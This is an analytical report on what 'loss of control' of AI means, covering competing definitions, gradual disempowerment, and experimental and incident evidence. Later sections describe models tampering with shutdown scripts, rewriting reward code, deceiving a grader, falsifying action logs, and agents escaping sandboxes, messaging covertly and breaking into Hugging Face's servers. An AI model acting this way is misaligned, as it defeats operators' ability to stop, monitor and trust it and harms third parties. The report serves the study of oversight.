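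The Safety Report divides active loss further by whether somebody designed or instructed the system to undermine control. For example, a saboteur might order an AI agent to lock out its operators. Researchers have paid most attention to active loss that nobody intended, and Uuk and colleagues limit their review to that. Their definition of loss of control is broader and covers any case in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, including one that is merely erratic. Casper and Mindermann include both active and passive loss, and add that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems. They also mention gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces their participation.

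Passive loss does not fit easily into the 2026 Safety Report's categories. According to ASIS International, the report classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside invented facts and faulty code. But an AI that approves loans exactly as the bank's managers asked has not malfunctioned, even if nobody at the bank could still do the job.

It is also hard to say when delegating becomes losing control. Uuk and colleagues cite four types of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described in 2020. He imagined a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. A car that acts on the passenger's intention infers that he probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the car takes him to the gym without waiting for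 a command, because he could benefit from a workout.

Uuk and colleagues regard the middle two types as a trade-off between safety and control. The passenger doesn't obviously lose control at any point, and his ability to change the arrangement probably matters more than which type it is. If he chose the car that takes him to the gym and can go back to an ordinary one tomorrow, he has delegated a decision that he can still take back.

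### The same words in other industries

Stix and colleagues also looked for a definition in industries with long experience of dangerous machines, but found that the meaning of "loss of control" varies even within a single industry. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, as the 737 MAX did when its software pushed the nose down, or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. Nuclear regulators use it for a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, and for radioactive material that has gone missing. In defence it can refer to an enemy gaining control of a weapon, to stolen information, or to a mishap in air combat.

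The researchers conclude that these definitions are of limited use for AI, partly because other industries have not had to allow for a machine that itself drives the loss of control. That is a good reason not to rely on them for active loss. But in aviation, a loss of control need not be permanent, and pilots train to recover from it. This usage works quite well for AI failures in which nothing resists correction.

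### Apollo Research's three degrees

Because the definitions differed, Stix and colleagues examined the events that researchers describe. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions, from the EU's Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the 2025 Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of their economic cost.

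The researchers wanted to compare these scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more damage and to stop the harm already under way. For example, switching off an AI that has helped to release a virus does not end the epidemic.

They then distinguished three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They based the boundary between the first two on a threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, or about $1.4 billion after inflation.

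They converted each estimated cost into a score with the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion).

Each additional point represents about 40% more damage, and the boundary of $1.4 billion has a score of 62. In one scenario, an AI that protects computer networks treats attempts to shut it down as threats and locks out the administrators. Hospitals and ports slow drastically, and recovery takes a long time. The researchers estimated the cost at $13.3 trillion, which scores 89 and counts as a bounded loss. They valued extinction at $543.5 trillion, which scores almost 100. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict, and none was a deviation.

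Stix and colleagues infer that researchers don't use "loss of control" to mean small events. In one case, a user asked Operator, an AI agent from OpenAI, only to find the cheapest option, and it made a purchase without permission. They therefore class this as a deviation rather than a loss of control. They think the EU's Code should exclude such cases too, because it treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market.

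The argument about the Code is persuasive, but the inference from the scenarios is weaker. The researchers looked mainly for works on the implications of future AI progress, and most of these did not use the phrase "loss of control". Writers concerned with catastrophes are likely to leave out small events, so the absence of such events from the scenarios is poor evidence about what the term covers.

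Few of the works gave details of how persistent an event would be, so the researchers used the same cost estimate for both axes of the graph. This puts every scenario on the diagonal, so the graph cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but very hard to stop. The researchers list such cases as a subject for future work. The estimates are also rough. The $13.3 trillion is an average of two figures, one about twenty times the other, based on what Hurricanes Maria and Sandy would have cost if they had hit the whole United States as hard as the places they did hit.

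Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain for their method, and they list how to quantify it as an open question. Their graph required a cost for each scenario, and it would be hard to put a dollar figure on people losing all influence over their governments while the economy kept growing. Still, two of the four strict scenarios come from arguments by Carlsmith and the philosopher Leonard Dung about the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Dung considers extinction its most likely form, and Carlsmith mentions extinction as one route to it, so the researchers gave both scenarios the cost of extinction. Their definition of strict loss could arguably cover a humanity that survives but no longer decides anything, but their method cannot measure that outcome.

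### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin and colleagues complain that writers on loss of control rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. This definition starts from what people want to achieve, not from what a machine does. People may be part of the system that achieves the goals, as a teacher is part of her own way of teaching.

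This kind of control has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and to change them when circumstances change. They need a working control loop. They also need requisite variety, meaning enough different responses for the disturbances they face. Finally, the goals of the system's parts must align with the overall goal and with one another. A driver whose bonus depends on speed may leave parcels out in the rain because his goal conflicts with the company's. Two departments can also conflict while both trying to help the company, as when one cuts warehouse staff and the other promises next-day delivery.

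AI can interfere with any of these requirements. It can lead people to set unreasonable goals by making them overestimate what it can do. Biased facial recognition can give the police false information, which is a failure of sensing. AI-generated evidence can present courts with more cases of forgery than they can handle. An AI system can also act against its owner's goals, as when an Air Canada chatbot offered a discount contrary to the airline's policy. In the courts example, judges lose control although no AI has gained any. Chin and colleagues therefore argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, and that they may be able to keep control of what matters to them without directly controlling AI.

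They conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause a loss of control, and that such losses have long been possible. For example, a newspaper whose printers went on strike in 1900 lost control of its deliveries in this sense. Their approach also helps answer an objection they mention, that people never had control over AI and so cannot lose it. A business that used to get its supplies reliably can lose control of them, whether or not it ever controlled the software.

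This broad definition is useful for finding out why something went wrong, but much less useful as a warning sign, because organisations fail to reach attainable goals every day. Chin and colleagues also let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as reliable. A railway that calls a train punctual if it arrives within fifteen minutes may have control of its timetable, then lose it by adopting a five-minute standard, even though the trains run as before. The framework distinguishes levels of control but has no scale for how serious a loss is, whereas Apollo's taxonomy attempts to provide one.

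### One case under every definition

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI agent to buy office supplies. The agent delegates the orders from one supplier to a separate process. At 10:00 the office manager tells the agent to stop, and her screen shows that it has. But the command never reaches the separate process, which keeps placing a $300 order every minute. At 10:40 she notices the charges and gets the bank to block the company's card. By then the process has placed 40 unwanted orders worth $12,000. Nobody is hurt, and the process has not tried to hide anything or resist being stopped.

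| Definition | Is this a loss of control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 International AI Safety Report | No | Blocking the card restored control quickly and cheaply |
| Singapore Consensus, in Casper and Mindermann | No | There was a clear path to regaining control |
| EU Code of Practice | Literally yes, but probably not as a systemic risk | The manager could not reliably shut the agent down, but the EU market was unaffected |
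| SB 53 | Not a reportable one | It caused no death or injury |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, on a plain reading | The system acted contrary to its operator's instruction |
| RAND | No | Oversight failed, but the consequences were not potentially catastrophic |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Probably, for 40 minutes | The operator could not prevent the unwanted orders |
| Uuk and colleagues | Arguably, but outside their review | Nobody could steer the process, but it was not seeking power |
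| Stix and colleagues | No, a deviation | A cost of $12,000 scores 28, far below the boundary of 62 |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, over purchasing | The company could not achieve its goal of stopping the orders |

Some of these answers depend on what counts as the system. The delegated process was following its last instruction, so it acted contrary to the operator's wishes only if it and the main agent count as one system. The EU's Code refers to a model, which Casper and Mindermann distinguish from an AI system that combines models with other components. A lawyer could argue that the fault was in the software that passed on commands, not in the model.

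The case does not fit well into the active or passive category either. The process did not try to defeat oversight, and the manager had not given it up. She issued the right command and reasonably believed from her screen that it had worked. Such accidents are common with older machines, but a two-category classification can easily miss them.

California would not require anyone to report the purchasing case. SB 53 obliges developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The model's developer might never hear about the orders. One kind of incident is reportable even if nobody is hurt, but nothing like it happened in the purchasing case. In such an incident, a model deceives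 its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

In the EU, the Code's definition affects which risks companies assess and reduce in advance. The AI Act's separate duty to report serious incidents depends on their consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An oversupply of paper would not qualify. Under both sets of rules, then, classifying the event as a loss of control makes little difference to whether anyone must report it.

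Using another definition for reporting would create different problems. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal list, companies would have to report so many minor faults that officials might overlook the important ones. Under the 2026 Safety Report's wording, companies might not report a problem until regaining control was already extremely costly or impossible.

Regulators could more usefully require a report whenever an agent in critical work keeps running for more than a few minutes after a stop command, whether or not it does any damage. In this case, a stop command did not reach a running process, the screen showed that everything had stopped, and nobody noticed for 40 minutes. The same fault in an agent that controls a water supply could kill people. Casper and Mindermann's companion report on AI agents includes interruptibility among its ten principles for managing them.

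Some deviations, such as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, are warnings of something worse. Stix and colleagues consider it an open question which ones are, and researchers will struggle to answer it if nobody records deviations.

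## Can people lose control while every machine does as it is told?

The office manager's agent kept buying supplies because her command to stop never reached part of it. But in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that even if every command arrived and every AI system did what its owner asked, people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. This loss of control would be passive, since no system would have to resist anyone.

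### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and his co-authors first argue that votes and laws only partly explain why institutions serve people as well as they do. Institutions also need people. Firms need workers, and customers with money to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and enough public consent to be obeyed. Communist hardliners who tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, an order that fully obedient machines would have carried out.

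AI could replace these contributions gradually. A firm that replaces its bookkeepers with cheaper software means no harm, but once it can do without most of its staff, it has less reason to pay them well or listen to them. Most people also get their income from wages. If wages shrink, firms do better by selling to whoever still has money, which may be governments or other automated firms.

| | What it needs from people now | What AI could supply instead | What people could lose |
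|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, and spending out of wages | Labour, management, and trade between automated firms | Income, and influence over what firms produce |
| Culture | People to create ideas and pass them on | Articles, songs and artificial companions | Influence over which ideas spread |
| State | Taxes on wages, officials, soldiers, consent | Taxes on automated firms, automated offices and police | The bargaining power behind their votes |

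A loss in one row speeds up losses in the others. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated firms has a reason to protect them from voters who want to restrict them. People with less income can support fewer newspapers, unions and parties. If AI systems also write most of what people read, they may persuade readers that handing over more work is sensible. Kulveit and his co-authors think the process could become irreversible because people would have lost the means to reverse it. Chin and colleagues quote their description of the result, in which people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the political part as a state that AI runs effectively but without democratic participation.

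Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of the claim that governments neglect people they do not need, because their governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, when they followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that oil had made them more authoritarian. Norway was already an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and has remained one. The evidence for the claim is therefore mixed, and a country's existing institutions seem to matter a good deal. The test is only partial because even an oil state needs soldiers and officials, and nobody has yet seen a state that needs hardly anyone.

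*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that comes from many agents and has no single defining event. A developer therefore cannot find it by testing one model before release. Managing it would fall largely to whoever decides how society uses AI and how people without jobs can meet their needs.

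### Getting what you measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar decline six years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He began by noting that machine learning works best on goals people can measure over a short time. For example, trial and error can find the message that gets Bob to vote for Alice, but it cannot show whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants.

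Christiano expected AI to widen this gap. A police force might ask for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security, and get them from systems that hide its failures and discourage people from complaining. At first people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to do this too, and it would again pursue something easy to measure. The early stage resembles the reverse adaptation of California's traffic planners. Californians could see what had gone wrong and correct it, but in Christiano's scenario human reasoning can no longer keep up.

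He thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people would be getting richer, and educated observers would disagree about whether the changes were good. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

The second part of Christiano's essay describes an active loss of control, in which systems seek influence for themselves and eventually stop cooperating, for example by ignoring a general's order. He presented the outcomes in both parts as likely results of failing to make AI systems do what people intend, whereas Kulveit and his co-authors claim that solving this problem would not be enough. These positions are closer than they sound, because a system that reduces complaints by discouraging them has done what the police chief literally asked for without doing what the public wanted.

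### Fifty checks a day

A hypothetical firm shows how oversight can shrink without anybody deciding to give it up. Its AI agents make 1,000 decisions a day, such as approving refunds or changing customers' contracts, and 1% of them are harmful. The staff can check 50 decisions, which they pick at random, and they recognise every harmful one they see. On average,

harmful decisions caught = decisions checked × share that are harmful = 50 × 0.01 = 0.5.

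The staff therefore catch, on average, 0.5 of the day's 10 harmful decisions, or one every two days. If the agents' work grows to 10,000 decisions a day, 100 of them are harmful, but the same staff still catch only 0.5 a day because the formula does not include the total number of decisions.

The staff would have trouble noticing that the harm had grown tenfold, because at either volume they would find nothing wrong on about 60% of days. To check the same proportion as before, the firm would need ten times as many reviewers.

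Random checks are a poor method, so a sensible firm would look for a better one. Suppose a second AI system screens all 10,000 decisions, flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900. It produces 189 flags. By checking 50 of these, the staff would catch about 24 harmful decisions a day, nearly fifty times as many as before. Screening is worth having, but the staff would depend on it and, if they checked only flagged decisions, would never see the ten harmful ones it missed. They could sample some unflagged decisions to estimate how many harmful ones it misses, but they would then check fewer flags.

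Competition affects how many reviewers the firm can afford. Suppose each check costs $10 and each harmful decision costs the firm $200 in compensation. A firm that checks all 10,000 daily decisions spends $100,000 a day. A rival that checks 50 at random spends $500 on checks and about $19,900 on compensation, so it can charge less. Unless customers will pay for the extra care, the careful firm has to check less or lose business, even if every owner would prefer a market in which everyone checked more.

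In this example, one random check in a hundred finds a harmful decision, so checking pays for itself only if each harmful decision would cost the firm more than $1,000. If each one does $5,000 of damage to customers, a law that made firms pay for all of it would make checking cheaper than not checking, because the careless rival would owe nearly $500,000 a day. The loss of oversight is therefore avoidable even under competition, but a single firm's good intentions are a weak defence against it. Governments that fear falling behind other countries face a similar problem when they write such laws.

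Some companies have added checks. According to The Straits Times, Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer to approve changes made with AI. But more review can wear people out. The newspaper cites an eight-month study at an American technology company, where AI brought a surge in productivity along with fatigue, burnout and worse decisions.

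### Evidence that people hand over their judgement

The firm's staff recognised every harmful decision they looked at. Real reviewers may do much worse, especially if they tend to accept what an AI system tells them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call one form of this "cognitive surrender", where people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning.

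They ran three experiments using questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven such questions; 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, and hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

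People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including questions on which they did not consult it. They consulted it on just over half of the questions and followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people who had access to it rated their confidence in their own answers at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone.

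The 79.8% exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that tempt people anyway. A rough correction assumes that people who did not consult it got 45.8% right, and that those who did would otherwise have done equally well. To bring the overall figure down to 31.5%, those who consulted the faulty chatbot must then have got only about 19% right. That is about 27 fewer right answers in every 100 consultations, which is still a large effect.

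Across all three experiments, with 1,372 participants, people accepted the AI's faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept these answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

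In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for right answers and told them after each question whether they were right. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that this made people far more likely to question and override bad advice, though faulty advice still lowered their accuracy. This is encouraging for organisations that can check results quickly, but less helpful to a hospital or ministry that may not learn for years whether a decision was right.

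Whether these people surrendered anything is debatable. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, distinguishes cognitive surrender, in which the machine's output replaces a person's judgement, from ordinary "offloading", in which the output supports it. Someone who uses a calculator to work out a mortgage payment still decides whether to take the mortgage. But the experiments mainly recorded people's answers and confidence, so they cannot fully separate thoughtless acceptance from a reasonable guess that chatbots are usually right. Shaw and Nave themselves say that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice. Their paper is also a preprint, and participants had little at stake in the laboratory puzzles.

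People may also lose the skill to work without a machine. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of Polish doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something other than AI may explain the drop. If AI was the cause, the doctors had become less able to work without it, much as Bainbridge expected of plant operators.

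In *Is AI slipping beyond human control?*, the software-company founder Prashanth Tondapu cites a 2026 IBM study of 2,000 technology executives. Of these, 77% said their use of AI was growing faster than their ability to govern it, and two-thirds said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. These are the executives' opinions, and IBM sells software for governing AI. Tondapu also describes how people extend an assistant's permissions in stages, with a good reason for each. The assistant first suggests meeting times, then moves appointments and sends emails, and finally gains access to payment details.

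The experiments show that people often accept bad advice, and the hospital study suggests that skills can fade. Neither shows that an institution serves people less once it needs them less, and Kulveit's argument about civilisation depends on that step. The argument also does not require anyone to stop thinking. An owner may consider every decision carefully and still replace her staff because her competitors have replaced theirs.

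The experiments apply more directly to the firm with fifty checks. If its reviewers rejected only a fifth of the harmful decisions they looked at, they would stop one every ten days instead of one every two days.

### Could aligned systems warn people?

Several AI safety researchers doubt that people could lose much influence if their AI systems were well aligned. They argue that such a system would warn its user that she was losing control and suggest what to do about it. It could also help rival firms or countries draft an agreement. In their view, a system that gave no warning as its user headed for ruin would not be properly aligned.

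Defenders of the hypothesis reply that a warning is useful only to someone who can act on it. The owner of the careful firm may understand her situation and still go bankrupt if she alone pays for more reviewers. People also have conflicting desires. Someone who would rather keep a comfortable arrangement may tell her assistant to stop raising the subject, and an obedient assistant will stop.

The critics are probably right about losses that one organisation can reverse. Managers who learn that nobody at their bank can still assess a loan could start training people again. The critics are less convincing about competition. Governments have had clear scientific warnings about climate change since at least 1990, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since then. AI might make agreements easier to design and enforce, but ignorance was not the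 main obstacle to cutting emissions.

### Votes and shares

Another objection is that people would keep their legal power. AI systems cannot vote, and they are somebody's property. If they did all the work, their owners would receive the profits, which governments could tax. People could hire AI systems to manage their investments, much as they now rely on fund managers. Critics who take this view worry more about a few people ending up with nearly all the power than about everybody losing it.

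Supporters answer that legal power can become a formality. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in what it collects and cannot spend the money as he likes. However, English kings lost their powers through open conflict. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 after a civil war, and James II fled the country in 1688. This weakens the comparison, because the history looks more like a struggle for power than like gradual disempowerment.

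Supporters have a better argument about security. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or state payments depends on the government to keep protecting that income. If the government no longer needs their work or taxes, they have little to bargain with besides their vote. Many people also own few shares or none, and the public often cannot buy shares in young private companies, where some of the largest gains occur.

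The two sides disagree partly because they mean control by different people. If a hundred shareholders and officials directed every AI system, some humans would still have control, but almost everyone would have lost control over their government and livelihood. This outcome seems easier to foresee than one in which even the owners become figureheads, since it requires only that the present owners keep what they have. The claim that owners would become figureheads needs an explanation of why powerful people would not notice and change their systems' instructions. Competition partly explains this, because an owner who insists on understanding every decision may lose to one who does not.

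### Earlier automation, and resistance

Earlier machines did not disempower people in this way. About four in ten American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than two in a hundred are now, yet most people found other work, and many more gained the vote over the same century. Supporters of the hypothesis reply that tractors replaced only some kinds of work, so people could move to jobs that machines could not do, whereas AI might eventually do those jobs too, including any new ones. This reply is logically sound, but it rests on a forecast. If people remain better or cheaper at enough valuable tasks, or if customers insist on human teachers and nurses, institutions will still need people.

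Jedlička objects that such scenarios leave out how people would respond. He examines Kulveit's account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Both include feedback that speeds the decline but none that slows it. In his view, they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people have responded to earlier technologies by forming movements, demanding laws and refusing products. People also act on what they expect, as well as on what has already happened. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and politics could likewise change because voters expect AI to take their jobs. He calls the scenarios technologically deterministic, a charge sociologists once made against Ellul.

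This criticism is strong against any claim that the slide would be smooth or inevitable, but weaker against the claim that the pressures exist, since resistance has to overcome them. Christiano allowed for popular movements but expected them to be badly directed. Events in 2026 fit both views. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow the advance of their models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him, as Tondapu notes. Yet PwC estimated that spending on data centres would reach about $800 billion that year.

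Jedlička does not present resistance as reassuring. He thinks conflict over AI may cause the worst disruption, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist. A government that felt threatened by such a conflict would have a strong reason to want police and soldiers who never refuse an order.

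## What do experiments and incidents with AI systems show?

Researchers have shown in experiments over several years that AI systems sometimes ignore instructions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Experimenters can repeat a test and change one condition at a time, but they mostly put models in invented situations. Incidents like this one happened on real computers, but much of the evidence about them comes from the companies whose systems went wrong.

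### Nineteen studies of older models

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies from 2024 and 2025. They used published arguments about how people could lose control of AI to identify eight properties that would make a system harder to control. They then asked how good the evidence was that current or near-future systems had each one.

Every study was judged on three kinds of validity. Construct validity means a test measures what it is meant to measure. A model that correctly says it is being tested may have worked this out, or it may have seen the same questions in its training data. Content validity means a test covers every part of the property being measured. A model that can copy its files to another computer has shown only part of what it would need to keep itself running there. External validity means the result would also hold outside the laboratory.

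Three authors scored the studies separately and settled differences by majority vote. A study that did badly on any kind of validity counted as "speculative". A study whose scores mostly called for caution made a property "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on its findings. Only a study with mostly good scores could make a property "highly" plausible or implausible.

| Property | Studies for and against | Verdict | Range under stricter and more lenient scoring |
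|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: pursuing goals over many steps without help | 3 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: copying itself and maintaining the copies | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation: learning a goal that fits only the training | 1 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
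| Persuasion: changing people's minds | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: earning reward without doing the task as intended | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: using knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
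| Strategic deception: misleading people to reach a goal | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues grade the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible" overall. This grade is not a probability, so it does not mean that loss of control is unlikely. They did not calculate a combined score because nobody knows whether a system with all eight properties would escape control.

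The main weakness was external validity. None of the 25 assessments, some of which covered different properties within the same study, gave it a good score. The work on self-preservation is typical. Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 models into invented crises in which the models faced shutdown and could keep pursuing their goal only by doing something harmful. Models resisted, but their stated reason was sometimes the good of the organisation. When a scenario leaves only one way to reach a goal, a model that takes it may just be solving the problem it was set, rather than trying to preserve itself.

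The evidence for reward hacking is somewhat firmer. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote the program that calculated their reward, which nobody had trained them to do. They did this in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training did not eliminate it.

The best study in the review, by Phuong and colleagues (2025), provides contrary evidence, because the models it tested failed at tasks that required situational awareness. But those models were released before mid-2025, and the review leaves out everything newer. The review also excludes passive loss of control, so it offers no evidence for or against gradual disempowerment.

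Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured alarming results, but they point out that the evidence still looked weak. They add that it may be impossible to responsibly obtain good evidence about the most dangerous properties. For example, testing whether a system could survive outside its developer's control would require letting it try.

### The dispute over shutdown tests

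Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, ran a much-discussed experiment in 2025 that is not among the 19. It gave models a series of simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. After the third problem, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next one. The model could alter the shutdown program.

OpenAI's o3 model prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. After Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", o3 still prevented it in 7 of 100 runs. Two other OpenAI models also did so, codex-mini in 12 runs and o4-mini in 1. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI all complied with the instruction.

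In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed that the models resisted shutdown because they had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which came first. This explanation is simpler than the one in many news reports, which treated the resistance as a machine trying to save itself. When the researchers repeated the test with a statement that allowing shutdown took priority, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting altogether.

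Palisade responded by testing more models with clearer instructions. Some newer models, including Grok 4, still interfered after being explicitly told not to, and the worst combination of model and wording led to interference in 97% of trials. Small changes in wording also had large effects. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message, although developers usually expect the opposite.

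Ambiguity therefore explains most of the original result for o3, whose rate fell from 79% to 7% and then to zero as the instructions became clearer. (Even with a true rate of 3%, there is about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no cases in 100 runs.) Ambiguity does not explain the later results, but none of the tests shows that a model valued its own survival. A model whose only goal was to finish the problems would have acted in the same way, just as Russell's robot resists being switched off only so that it can fetch the coffee.

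Why a model fails to stop matters less to an operator than to a theorist. A driver expects the brakes to work without having to explain that stopping has priority over arriving. By that standard, a stop command that depends on careful wording is a poor one, even if self-preservation does not explain the failure.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI's products use. OpenAI intended them to work in sandboxes,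 closed environments without access to the internet or to one another, but they shared one internal service that supplied them with software.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, produced a second account with a scientist from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July one of them concluded that its task was impossible and found a way to leave messages for others through the software service. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its filters against hacking turned off.

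Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden strings. But they had read a published description of ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would read their logs and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have submitted the strings and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the supposed grader.

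This search led them to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and shared them. Over the next three days about 700 agents joined an attack that used both such credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

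No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's tasks. These are 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join these discussions the longer they had worked.

The agents' behaviour fits some parts of instrumental convergence better than others. As the theory predicts, they sought access, computing power and information far beyond what they had been given, but they gave lower priority to protecting themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but could produce useful information for the others. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, one agent assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

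Some AI agents have tried to hide what they were doing. At least a fifth of the agents that METR examined showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying small parts of it. In their written reasoning, these agents discussed deceiving the automatic grader, not people. This is only partly reassuring, since people use the same records to find out what agents have done.

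METR's account has limits. OpenAI decided which dates it covered and could remove confidential details, although METR says no unexplained removal affected its conclusions. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, did much of the reading. It made errors, and its assessments often favored the agents whose transcripts it was reading. METR did not catch it lying but could not be confident that it would have detected a lie.

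### Why it took so long to stop them

OpenAI had warnings well before the attack, as this timeline from the two August accounts shows.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over the software service, and shut it down |
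| 7 July | Hacking tests resume with a new copy of the service |
| 8 July | Agents find another way to exchange messages |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | An alarm reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and stops the tests |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model |

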